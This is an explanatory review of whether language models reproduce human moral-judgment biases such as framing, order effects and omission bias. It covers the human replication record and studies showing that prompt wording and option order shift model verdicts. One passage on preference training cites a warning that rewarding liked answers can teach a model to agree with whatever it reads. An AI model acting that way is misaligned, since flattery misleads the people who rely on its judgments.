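# Do language models share human biases in moral judgment?

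## The biases in question and how a model comes to answer moral questions

Psychologists call people's moral judgments biased when they shift in a consistent direction in response to something that many people think should not matter, such as the wording of a question. The economist Thomas Schelling once asked his students whether a tax bonus for having a child should be larger for rich families or for poor ones, and they chose the poor. He then took families with children as the baseline, so that the same difference in tax became a surcharge on childless couples, and asked whether the rich or the poor should pay the larger surcharge. This time the students chose the rich.

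McCaffery and Baron (2003) retell the episode in *Heuristics and Biases in Thinking about Tax*, and figures from their own questions about marriage show why the two answers conflict. Suppose a poor couple pays $5,000 in tax without a child and $3,000 with one, while a rich couple pays $36,000 and $30,000. A child then saves the poor couple $2,000 and the rich couple $6,000. The rich couple's $6,000 looks like a gift to people who don't need it when it is called a bonus for having a child, but like the rich carrying their share when it is called a surcharge on the childless. Both names describe the same gap, which can't be larger for the poor, as the first answer requires, and also larger for the rich, as the second does.

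A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People now ask these programs moral questions and get fluent judgments back. Because the models learned from text that people wrote, they might well have picked up human biases. But later training pushes their answers in directions that ordinary writing does not, so they might not have.

### Five human biases

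A *framing effect* is a change of verdict caused by describing the same case in different words. For example, drivers who resent a ten-cent surcharge for paying by card will happily pass up a ten-cent discount for paying in cash. In moral dilemmas, much of the effect comes from the verbs, with "kill" drawing people toward inaction and "save" toward action. As a precaution, *Moral judgment reloaded*, a validation study of a set of dilemmas, leaves both words out of the final question and asks about "throwing" one person overboard and "keeping" the others.

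An *order effect* occurs when the verdict on a case changes because of which cases came before it, even though the wording of the case stays the same. For example, a teacher who has just read a wholly copied essay may overlook a borrowed paragraph that would have earned a warning if read first. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* explains that experimenters often use two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a switch diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large man into the trolley's path. Participants judge both, in varying order. If the verdict on the switch depends on whether it came first or second, that is an order effect by the definition in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*.

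*Omission bias* loosely means judging harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. The problem with this definition is that someone who declines to act may simply prefer the outcome of inaction. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the bias more strictly as a preference for not acting that persists when the outcomes of acting and not acting are swapped. For example, an adviser has this bias if they would let an already scheduled operation go ahead but would not schedule it themselves, though the patient and the risks are the same.

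Testing for omission bias requires *paired frames*, two versions of one case with the same two possible outcomes but with the default or the question reversed. Lee and colleagues built one such pair about a badly injured deer. In the first version, a friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend euthanize the deer. In the second, the friend will euthanize it unless stopped, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Someone with a settled view about the deer must answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Two "no" answers, which leave the deer suffering in the first version and dead in the second, count as omission bias, and two "yes" answers count as action bias. However, two "no" answers could also come from a *yes–no bias*, a tendency to answer "no" (or "yes") whatever the question is.

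The *identifiable victim effect* is giving more to one identified person than to a group described by statistics whose members have the same need. For example, a donor sends $50 for the operation of a girl whose photograph they have seen, but $10 to a fund for two hundred children who need the same operation. The related bias of *scope insensitivity* is valuing an outcome about the same however many lives it involves, as when that donor would give $10 whether the fund served two hundred children or twenty thousand. The causes are disputed. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on data visualization, describes two competing explanations. One is that empathy numbs as numbers grow, and the other is that people avoid feeling compassion for crowds because it would be too distressing and sometimes too expensive.

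*In-group favoritism* is giving more weight to members of one's own group than to outsiders in the same position. For example, a manager might excuse a late report from their own team but complain about an equally late one from another team.

### What a test of a model can find

Suppose that 60% of people approve of an action when the question uses the word "save" and 45% when it uses "kill", a shift of 15 points. A model whose approval falls by about as much reproduces the human bias. A fall of 40 points would be *amplification*, a bias in the same direction as the human one but larger. A model whose approval does not change lacks the bias, and one whose approval rises under "kill" reverses it. A model may also have a bias that people lack. The usual candidate is the yes–no bias, which does not appear in human responses, according to the news site PsyPost.

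Researchers often reduce a bias to a score. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compare a model's average answers to a neutral prompt and to one containing the element suspected of triggering the bias, then scale the difference to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means a shift in the same direction as the human bias, and a negative score means a shift in the opposite direction.

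Such a score, however, doesn't show whether a model reproduces a human bias or amplifies it. That requires a human score on the same material. A score near zero is also ambiguous. The model may judge the case consistently, give one stock answer to everything, or shift one way on half the cases and the other way on the rest, so that the shifts cancel out in the average. McCaffery and Baron found inconsistencies in both directions among their human subjects, and a model could show them too.

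### Where in training a bias could enter

Most companies publish little about how they train their models, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of training a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The sequence of stages they describe is a fair guide to how language models are generally trained.

Training begins with text prediction, or pretraining. The program takes a stretch of text, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The result is a *base model*, which continues text and has had no training as an assistant. Pretraining is the most obvious way for human biases to enter a model. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) explain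 in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that a system built to predict words tends to repeat the patterns that recur most. If people condemn harmful acts in print more often than harmful failures to act, the model will learn that imbalance.

The next stage is supervised finetuning, or instruction tuning in the narrow sense. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now from prompts paired with good responses. It also learns the habits of judgment in those responses, which come from the people who wrote them or, as with the synthetic examples in Olmo 3's reasoning data, from another model.

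The model then learns from preferences. In the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to produce answers that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the second model and trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes. A base model that has gone through these steps is an *instruction-tuned model*. Learning from preferences can introduce biases that have little to do with how people judge moral cases. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2025) warns that rewarding answers that raters like can teach a model to agree with whatever it reads and to present itself in a socially desirable light. Raters who prefer caution could also teach it that advising against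 action is the safe reply.

The last stage produces a *reasoning model*, which writes out intermediate reasoning, its *chain of thought*, before it answers. The main tool is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems and a fixed rule, rather than human judgment, checks the results. This works for arithmetic and code, but no such rule exists for the injured deer. Training on checkable problems can therefore affect moral verdicts only indirectly, by changing how the model works toward any answer. Longer reasoning might expose an inconsistency, or it might produce better excuses for the model's first inclination.

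In practice, these training stages overlap. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on written-out reasoning during supervised finetuning, before any reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues had also deliberately mixed instruction data and reasoning traces into a late phase of the base model's training. A bias in a modern base model is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary human text than the same bias in an older one.

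A bias can also originate at one stage and appear at another. Itzhak and colleagues distinguish a *latent* bias, acquired in pretraining, from the *observed* bias in the model's answers, which finetuning may only reveal. They add chance as a third possible source, since two training runs on identical data can differ in the order of examples and in their initial random values.

### Testing a model like a participant

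Researchers typically take a dilemma from a study of people, add an instruction such as "answer yes or no", and send the same prompt to the model many times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. They then change one thing, such as the verb, and repeat the process.

The answers to one prompt can differ because the model does not produce an answer directly. It produces a score $z_i$ for each possible next token, and the software draws a token at random with probability

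$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that the user can often choose. Suppose that only "yes" and "no" are in play and "yes" scores one point higher. At temperature 1 the model answers "yes" 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. At 0 the software just takes the top-scoring token, and the answer is always "yes".

The temperature setting can change how large a bias appears. At temperature 0, a rewording that lowers the underlying chance of "yes" from 52% to 48% looks like a complete reversal, while one that lowers it from 90% to 60% doesn't change the answer. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) notes that common software for running models can give different outputs for the same prompt even at 0. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), however, found that three small open models (Gemma-3-4b-it, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B)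 gave practically the same ratings to identical prompts, and that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 made no significant difference.

Some models decline to answer, typically saying that an AI has no moral preferences. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used a standard follow-up that asked the model to pick one of the options. Other studies drop the refusals, which is risky because "kill" may trigger refusals when "save" does not, leaving the two wordings with different sets of cases. Lee and colleagues count a scenario only if both versions get a readable answer.

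Studies of language models face two further problems that have no close parallel in studies of people. Classic dilemmas, and much discussion of them, may be in the training data, so that a model recognizes the case instead of judging it. Companies also update models without notice. Lin points out that a study conducted partly before and partly after an update compares two systems under one name, so a result means little without the model version and the date.

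### Why 1,000 answers are not 1,000 people

If half of 1,000 randomly chosen people approve of an action, the margin of error is about three percentage points, and it applies to the population they were drawn from. If half of 1,000 answers from one model approve, the margin is the same, but it applies only to how often that model, at that temperature, would approve in reply to that exact prompt. It doesn't cover other dilemmas, paraphrases of the same one, or other models. Lin lists treating such answers as independent participants among the standard statistical mistakes in the field, because it makes the results look far more certain than they are.

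Testing more models helps less than one would hope. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models are not independent of one another either, because they learn from overlapping collections of web text, and newer ones learn partly from the output of older ones. Adding cases is usually more useful than repeating the same ones. Lee and colleagues, for example, compute their margins over 218 different scenarios.

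People's ratings vary because people differ, whereas a model's ratings of one prompt vary because of random sampling, and the experimenter may have set how random the sampling is.

That difference carries over into *Cohen's d*, the usual measure of the size of a shift, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of the scores). Suppose five people rate the wrongness of an act, on a scale from 1 to 7, as 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and five others rate a reworded version as 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The averages are 5 and 4, the standard deviation in each group is 1.58, and d is 1 ÷ 1.58, or about 0.63. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though Cohen called these thresholds arbitrary, according to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the example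 of an intervention that reliably reduces suicide with a d of only 0.1, an effect that would still matter.

A model might rate the first version 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6, and the second 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. The averages are 5.2 and 4.8, a shift of 0.4 points, compared with a full point for the people. But the standard deviation is only 0.45, so d is about 0.9. Judged by d alone, the model amplifies the human bias, even though its ratings moved less than half as far. If it had answered 5 every time to one version and 4 every time to the other, the standard deviation would be zero and d would be undefined. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reports that Park and colleagues had this problem with GPT-3.5. A claim of amplification based on d therefore needs the raw averages as well.

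## What experiments on people found, and which results held up

Any claim that a model amplifies a human bias depends on an accurate measurement of that bias in people. Psychologists have measured some of these biases in dozens of experiments and others in a handful, and several famous results shrank or vanished when other teams repeated the experiments. Two kinds of study are especially useful for judging which results hold up. A *meta-analysis* pools many experiments into one estimate and gives more weight to the precise ones. In a *preregistered* study, the researchers publish their plan before they collect data, so they can't secretly choose the most favorable analysis afterwards.

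### Lives saved and lives lost

The standard test of framing is the disease problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). Participants chose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people in the United States. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. According to *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, by McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), 72% of the first group chose the certain program, compared with only 22% of the second group.

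Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, tested the effect of wording in dilemmas where one set of people or another must die. Half of the participants read a "kill" wording and half read a "save" wording of the same outcomes. More people agreed to divert the trolley when the wording was about saving the five than when it was about killing the one. *Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma* also reports an effect of wording among 591 undergraduates, who each read a positive, neutral or negative version of one dilemma. Other changes of wording have much smaller effects. For example, people are only slightly more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy".

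McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same moral options by either their good or their bad outcomes. When different people read the two versions, the average effect was d = 0.50. The effect was about the same size in students and other adults, and in online and laboratory studies. It was slightly smaller when no lives were at stake (0.43, against 0.51 when they were), but the difference was not significant.

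The published studies probably overstate the effect. Small experiments with weak results were scarce, and many results were right at the threshold of statistical significance, which suggests that journals rejected weaker results or that researchers adjusted their analyses until they reached significance. McDonald and colleagues estimated what the missing experiments would have shown by adding 93 hypothetical results to make the overall pattern symmetrical, which lowered d to 0.22. The correction assumes that the gap in the pattern comes from unpublished studies, so 0.22 is also an estimate, but it is still clearly above zero.

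Individual experiments also differ widely from the average. The 1981 percentages convert to a d of about 1.2 by a standard method, while experiments using the original disease problem average 0.55. A model that shifts by 50 percentage points on the disease problem therefore shifts as much as Tversky and Kahneman's participants did, but much more than people in a typical later experiment.

### Which case came first

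Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with two other groups and found that the order of the cases affected all three groups' judgments by similar amounts, even though philosophers know the trolley cases well. The study did not rule out that the philosophers had answered in a hurry, had no settled opinion, or specialized in something else.

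Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested those excuses on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two cases on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was the switch case, and the other was either Push, which is much like the case of the large man, or Drop, in which a lever drops the victim onto the track.

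The switch case got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second (d = 0.62). Ratings of the harsher cases changed less, and in the other direction. Drop fell from 4.8 when it came first to 4.3 when it came second, and Push fell from 5.5 to 5.2. People apparently judged the first case on its own and then kept their second answer close to the first. As a result, 45% rated Push and the switch case equally bad or good when Push came first, but only 24% did when the switch case came first.

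Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order effect did not detectably shrink. Expertise didn't help either. When the harsher case came first, the share giving both cases the same rating rose from 26% to 56% among professors who specialized in ethics and from 42% to 52% among other philosophers. The larger rise among specialists may be due to chance, but it is no evidence that they are less affected by order.

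The same participants also answered two problems modeled on the disease problem, one in each wording. On the first, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics. On the second, both groups' answers moved toward those given to the opposite wording. The psychologist David Mandel has objected that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 will die" as "at least 400", which would make it sensible to answer the two versions differently. If that were the whole explanation, the wording should have had the same effect on the second problem as on the first.

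One result from 2012 did not replicate. In that study, the order of the cases also changed how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Endorsement was 62% in one order and 46% in the other. In 2015 it was 59% with the switch case first and 62% with it second, which is no real difference. So the evidence that order changes verdicts on cases is much stronger than the evidence that it changes people's principles.

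Other teams have found order effects too. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* lists six publications that report them, but the list doesn't show how many attempts failed and went unpublished. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) proposes that order changes only the verdicts on acts people normally accept, and only when an act they reject comes immediately before. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results roughly fit this. Ratings of the switch case changed most, but ratings of Push also changed a little, so the first "only" is too strong. A test that always puts the switch case first would find only a small order effect even in people.

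### Causing harm and letting it happen

In 1991 Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron wrote a story about a club tennis player, John, who is about to face a much better player, Ivan, in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one version, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing. In both versions, John hopes Ivan will get a stomach ache, and Ivan does.

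Spranca and colleagues showed every version to each participant, and critics doubted that the effect would survive if people saw only one. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, replicated the effect in a preregistered experiment that showed 313 Americans only one version each. People rated John's conduct as more immoral when he recommended the dressing (d = 0.45). In a second story, about a witness who protects the guilty driver in a car accident, they rated lying to the police as more immoral than telling them nothing (d = 0.47).

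It is less certain what this effect measures. Participants also thought that the people who acted had intended the harm more, with a d of 0.28 in the tennis story and 0.58 in the accident story. If they assumed that John was less determined to hurt Ivan when he stayed silent, they had an ordinary reason to blame him less. Spranca and colleagues had shown people all the versions partly to make it obvious that John's intention was always the same. In the accident story, the witness who acts also lies, which many people consider a separate wrong.

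Rating John's conduct after the fact is also different from deciding what to do, and the strict definition of omission bias is about decisions. Ilana Ritov and Baron's 1990 work on vaccination comes closer to that definition. Suppose that flu kills 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children, while a vaccine prevents the flu but kills 5 in 10,000 through side effects. A parent who refuses the vaccine doubles the child's risk of dying to avoid causing the death. Ritov and Baron found a clear preference for not vaccinating, even when that carried an equal or greater risk of harm. Later research by David Asch and colleagues extended the finding to parents' real decisions.

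Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb objected that vaccination was a poor test because people may have fixed beliefs about vaccines that have nothing to do with acting or not acting. The experiments also asked people to trade one small probability against another instead of simply asking whether they would vaccinate.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a preregistered meta-analysis, pooled 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average effect of 0.45, on a measure nearly identical to Cohen's d. The 95% confidence interval was 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be anywhere from small to nearly large. Tests for publication bias had mixed results. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions.

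That last result complicates research on models, because a question like "should I do it, yes or no?" requires a decision, and the human effect is weaker for decisions. Cheung and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people and language models the same questions.

### One child or many

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and short description of a hungry girl, and others had statistics about food shortages in Africa. People gave an average of $2.83 when the letter described the girl and $1.17 when it had statistics, an effect size (d) of roughly 0.9.

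Other participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. They gave $1.36 for the girl and $1.26 in response to the statistics. The lesson made people consistent, but only by making them less generous to the girl. Small and colleagues then tested whether people had taken the lesson as a hint that they gave too much to individuals. Rewording it to say that people react *less* strongly to statistics made no detectable difference.

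In a third experiment, people gave $2.38 when the letter described only the girl but $1.43 when it also included the statistics. In a fourth, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave less to the girl than people who had just described their feelings. Neither task significantly changed what people gave in response to the statistics.

In 2005 Tehila Kogut and Ritov separated the effects of two features of the girl's letter, that it identifies the person in need and that it describes only one. Students in Israel read about either one sick child or eight who needed an expensive drug, with or without names, ages and pictures. They offered more for one identified child than for eight identified children. Without the identifying details, the number of children made no difference to what they offered.

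These findings became famous, but later evidence for them has been weak. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of 41 comparisons found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, equivalent to a d of about 0.10. The effect was reliable mainly for single victims and for appeals with features such as a photograph of a child in poverty. One of the studies, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the data to adjust for publication bias, the average correlation fell to 0.002.

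Maier and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the girl's letter, using hypothetical donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication. Identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in giving (upper limit 0.3%), compared with 6% in the original. A preregistered repeat of Kogut and Ritov's experiment with 1,835 Americans also found no advantage for a single identified child.

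*New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a review by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam, which concludes that the identifiable victim effect also failed in field experiments. This suggests that the use of hypothetical money doesn't explain the failures. Naming a child may still raise more money in particular appeals, but as a general human tendency the effect now looks tiny or absent. That makes the result about the lesson doubtful too, because a lesson can't remove a preference that people don't have.

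### How many lives

The failed replication of Kogut and Ritov's experiment is a reasonable demonstration of scope insensitivity. Participants offered about $3 on average whether one child needed the drug or eight. The total cost was $500,000 in both cases, so each dollar would have done eight times as much good for the group. However, participants could offer at most $5, and many did, so the limit may have hidden some extra generosity toward the group.

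In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found a related tendency to prefer saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 at risk over saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the original experiments in five rounds with 4,799 participants. Both repeats of one experiment found the original effect, but all three repeats of the other found the reverse, with people preferring to save the smaller proportion. Since the direction depends on the procedure, people have no single preference that a model could share or reverse.

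In some settings, people's moral decisions do depend on the number of lives at stake. *Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma* reports that the students' decisions changed with whether 5 or 15 workers would live. So a model whose answers never change with the number of lives is not simply reproducing human judgments.

### Own group and other groups

In 1971 Henri Tajfel and colleagues ran the classic experiments on how little it takes to produce in-group favoritism. They told schoolboys in Bristol that they were being grouped by how they estimated the number of dots on a screen, or by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but assigned them at random. Each boy then divided money between other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group, and could give none to himself. The boys favored their own group, and many gave it less money than they could have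 when that put it further ahead of the other group.

*Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled later experiments and found that people cooperate more with members of their own group (d = 0.32). The effect was larger in games where people depended on each other's choices (0.42) than in games where one person divided money and the other had no say (0.19). Some of the favoritism therefore seems to come from expecting one's own group to return the favor. That reason doesn't apply to a model choosing between two strangers, so 0.19 is probably the better benchmark.

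The larger repeat of Kogut and Ritov's experiment found no benefit from identifying a victim, but its American participants offered less for children described as Russian than for children described as American (d = 0.24). This difference may reflect opinions about Russia in particular, so the result may not apply to outsiders in general.

### Which effects are secure

The table ranks the effects from most to least well supported by evidence, not by size. The order effect, for instance, is larger than the average framing effect but has less evidence behind it.

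| Rank | Effect in people | Typical size (d) | Main reason for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Framing as lives saved or lost | 0.22 to 0.50 | Survives correction for publication bias |
| 2 | In-group favoritism | 0.19 to 0.42 | Many experiments, but mostly on sharing and cooperation rather than moral verdicts |
| 3 | Order, when a harsher case precedes the switch case | About 0.6 | Large samples, but a narrow set of dilemmas |
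| 4 | Harsher judgment of harmful acts than of harmful omissions | About 0.45 | Successful replication, but a wide margin of error and weaker evidence for decisions |
| 5 | Insensitivity to the number or proportion of lives | No settled figure | Results vary with the procedure |
| 6 | Identifiable victim effect | 0 to 0.10 | Large replications found nothing |

It means less to say that a model amplifies an effect when the effect is lower in the table. Suppose a model gives more to a named child than to a group, with a d of 0.5. That bias is weaker than the one people showed in Small and colleagues' first experiment, but five times as strong as Lee and Feeley's average for people. If Maier and colleagues are right, people don't have this bias at all.

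## Experiments that reword or reformat the same dilemma

Framing is the best supported of the human biases, but testing for it in a model is harder than it looks. A model's verdict can also change when the researcher relabels the options or reverses their order, even if the wording of the dilemma stays the same. A 15-point gap between the "save" and "kill" wordings under one set of labels may therefore disappear or reverse under another.

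### Labels and positions

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto (2024) gave similar cases to language models and reported that most of them, like people, preferred to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the test on Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model from 2023, and got almost the same results as Takemoto had for that model. They then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model chose "(B)" nearly every time it gave a valid answer, and almost all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

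One model always answered "(B)" but still appeared to have moral preferences, because the software that generated the cases had not balanced the order of the options. In cases about numbers, the option that spared more people came first about three times in four, and so did the options that spared pets, the elderly and men. A model that answered "Case 1" every time could therefore seem to favor all of these.

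Oh and Demberg balanced the cases and wrote 16 versions of the prompt, with small differences in details such as labels, order and punctuation. The largest of the four open models they tested this way, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (2024), gave the same verdict in all 16 versions for only 12.6% of cases, and the other three did so for 1.3% or less. This is a strict test, because even a model with a 90% chance of keeping its original answer after each change would keep it through all 15 changes in only about 21% of cases (0.9¹⁵). On average, one change altered 16% of the largest model's verdicts when the labels stayed "Case 1" and "Case 2", and 25% when they became letters.

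The instability also depended on whom the model had to choose between. For dilemmas whose two options differed in a single respect, Oh and Demberg compared three versions of each prompt and counted a flip unless all three verdicts agreed. Verdicts decided by coin toss would flip 75% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct flipped 16% of the time when the choice was between humans and pets, 22% when it was between more and fewer people, and 70% when it was between men and women. So the model had fairly firm preferences about species and numbers and almost none about gender. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas, but a person with no preference between saving a man and saving a woman might also choose differently from one day to the next.

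The control cases give stronger evidence because they offered a choice between killing pedestrians and sparing them, with no competing consideration. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct chose correctly 99% of the time with numbered cases, but only 79% of the time when the option labeled "(B)" came before the one labeled "(A)". An unfamiliar layout can therefore produce wrong answers even when the right one is obvious.

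The order in which options are listed still affects newer models' answers. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked GPT-5.2 and models from the Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama 4 families which of two moral violations was worse. Each of the 30 sets of pairs (six per model) should yield a ranking of seven moral principles. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the outcome in 26 of the 30 sets. GPT-5.2 changed least, with the same outcome in three of its six sets.

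Counting changed rankings is a strict test, because seven principles make 21 pairs and a different result in one close pair can change the ranking. But some changes were much larger. In one of Grok's sets, the principle whose violation ranked worst in one order ranked second least bad in the other. Wasson and colleagues also ran the models without reasoning and read each choice from the first token's probabilities, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

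Researchers usually correct for order effects by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers. This cancels out a preference for the first option, but a model that always picks the first option then scores exactly 50% on everything, the same as a model that judges the two options equal. Averaging can also produce a consistent ranking where there was none. When Wasson and colleagues pooled all the answers from each model, four of the five models had neat and very similar rankings, with physical harm at the top. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking didn't match any of the separate sets of answers behind it.

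### The trolley problem under different prompts

In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It first argued for the sacrifice, but as they rephrased the question and kept asking, it sometimes argued against it. They didn't count the answers to each phrasing, so the reversals may be due to randomness in how ChatGPT generates answers rather than to the wording.

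They then showed six of these answers, three on each side, to Americans who had to judge either the switch case or the case of the large man on the bridge. The advice shifted judgments in both cases and reversed the majority view in the bridge case. The effect was about the same whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". When asked how they would have judged without advice, 80% of participants gave the same verdict, but these hypothetical verdicts still leaned toward the advice each person had read. The analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 people who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. People who had barely read the advice were the most likely to fail that check, so the result probably overstates its influence on users in general.

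*Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?* (2025), by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early reasoning model. The prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o said yes 42% of the time and o1-mini 99%. In the bridge dilemma, GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the man, while o1-mini did so 40% of the time. Pfeffer and colleagues wondered whether better reasoning makes models more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm one person for a greater total benefit. They used only one prompt for each dilemma and called for further work.

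In March 2026, Himmelreich took up that call in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, testing GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models from 2025, o3-mini and o3. He wrote three variants of the original prompt and collected 100 answers to each variant from each model. In the first, he asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No". In the second, he described the scenario in full, and in the third, he asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible".

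GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 14% of its answers, both with the original prompt and when "No" came first. That rose to 100% when the prompt described the case and 99% when the question was about permissibility. All four models endorsed pulling the lever at least 94% of the time on those last two variants, so the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models disappeared.

Most of the change in GPT-4o's answers came from replies that had originally taken no side. On the original prompt, 69 of its 100 replies were refusals or discussions that reached no verdict, and another 17 were "no". With the full description, all of these became "yes". Himmelreich attributes the original refusals to the request for personal advice, "Should I...?", but this can't be the whole explanation, because the full description kept "Should I pull the lever?" and got no refusals. When he changed "I" to "you"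 in the original prompt, GPT-4o gave a clear answer 97% of the time, and 59% of answers were "no". So the wording affected which verdict the model gave as well as whether it gave one. The permissibility question also differs in meaning, since a person can think an act permissible without thinking that anyone should do it.

The reasoning models were much more consistent on the trolley case. o3-mini endorsed pulling the lever in every answer to all four prompts, and o3 did so in 86% to 97% of its answers, with refusals making up most of the rest. In a further variant, "yes" meant leaving the lever alone. Both reasoning models switched to "no", consistent with their earlier answers, apart from some refusals by o3. GPT-4o-mini, which had said "yes" to nearly everything, still said "yes" 91% of the time. This looks like a yes–no bias, which researchers can isolate by asking each question in two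 forms, one where "yes" means acting and one where it means not acting.

The reasoning models were no longer consistent in the footbridge dilemma. The table shows the share of answers that endorsed pushing the man, with any refusals in brackets.

| Model | Original prompt | "No or Yes" | Case described in full | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% (2%) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
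| o3-mini | 2% (86%) | 2% (52%) | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 5% (55%) | 6% (28%) | 43% (30%) | 9% (3%) |

The reasoning models appear far more utilitarian than the others when prompted with the full description, but GPT-4o-mini appears the most utilitarian of the four when the prompt asks only about permissibility. Only GPT-4o gives the same verdict on the bridge case under every prompt. The consistency of o3-mini on the trolley case therefore can't be generalized to other models or cases, and it may be partly due to how familiar the case is.

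GPT-4o's answers also changed between test dates. On March 5, it answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time. On March 14, with the same prompt, settings and listed model version, it did so 14% of the time. Random sampling probably doesn't explain the drop, because the March 5 rate stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of a run of 1,000 answers. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other surrounding software, but he couldn't check because he hadn't recorded the code that OpenAI returns with each answer to identify such changes. If he had tested one wording on March 5 and another on March 14, the 16-point difference would have looked like a framing effect.

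### The same lives as gains or losses

Himmelreich did not test whether models answer differently when the same outcome is described as lives saved or as lives lost. Two broad surveys of cognitive bias in models do test framing, but mostly outside moral dilemmas.

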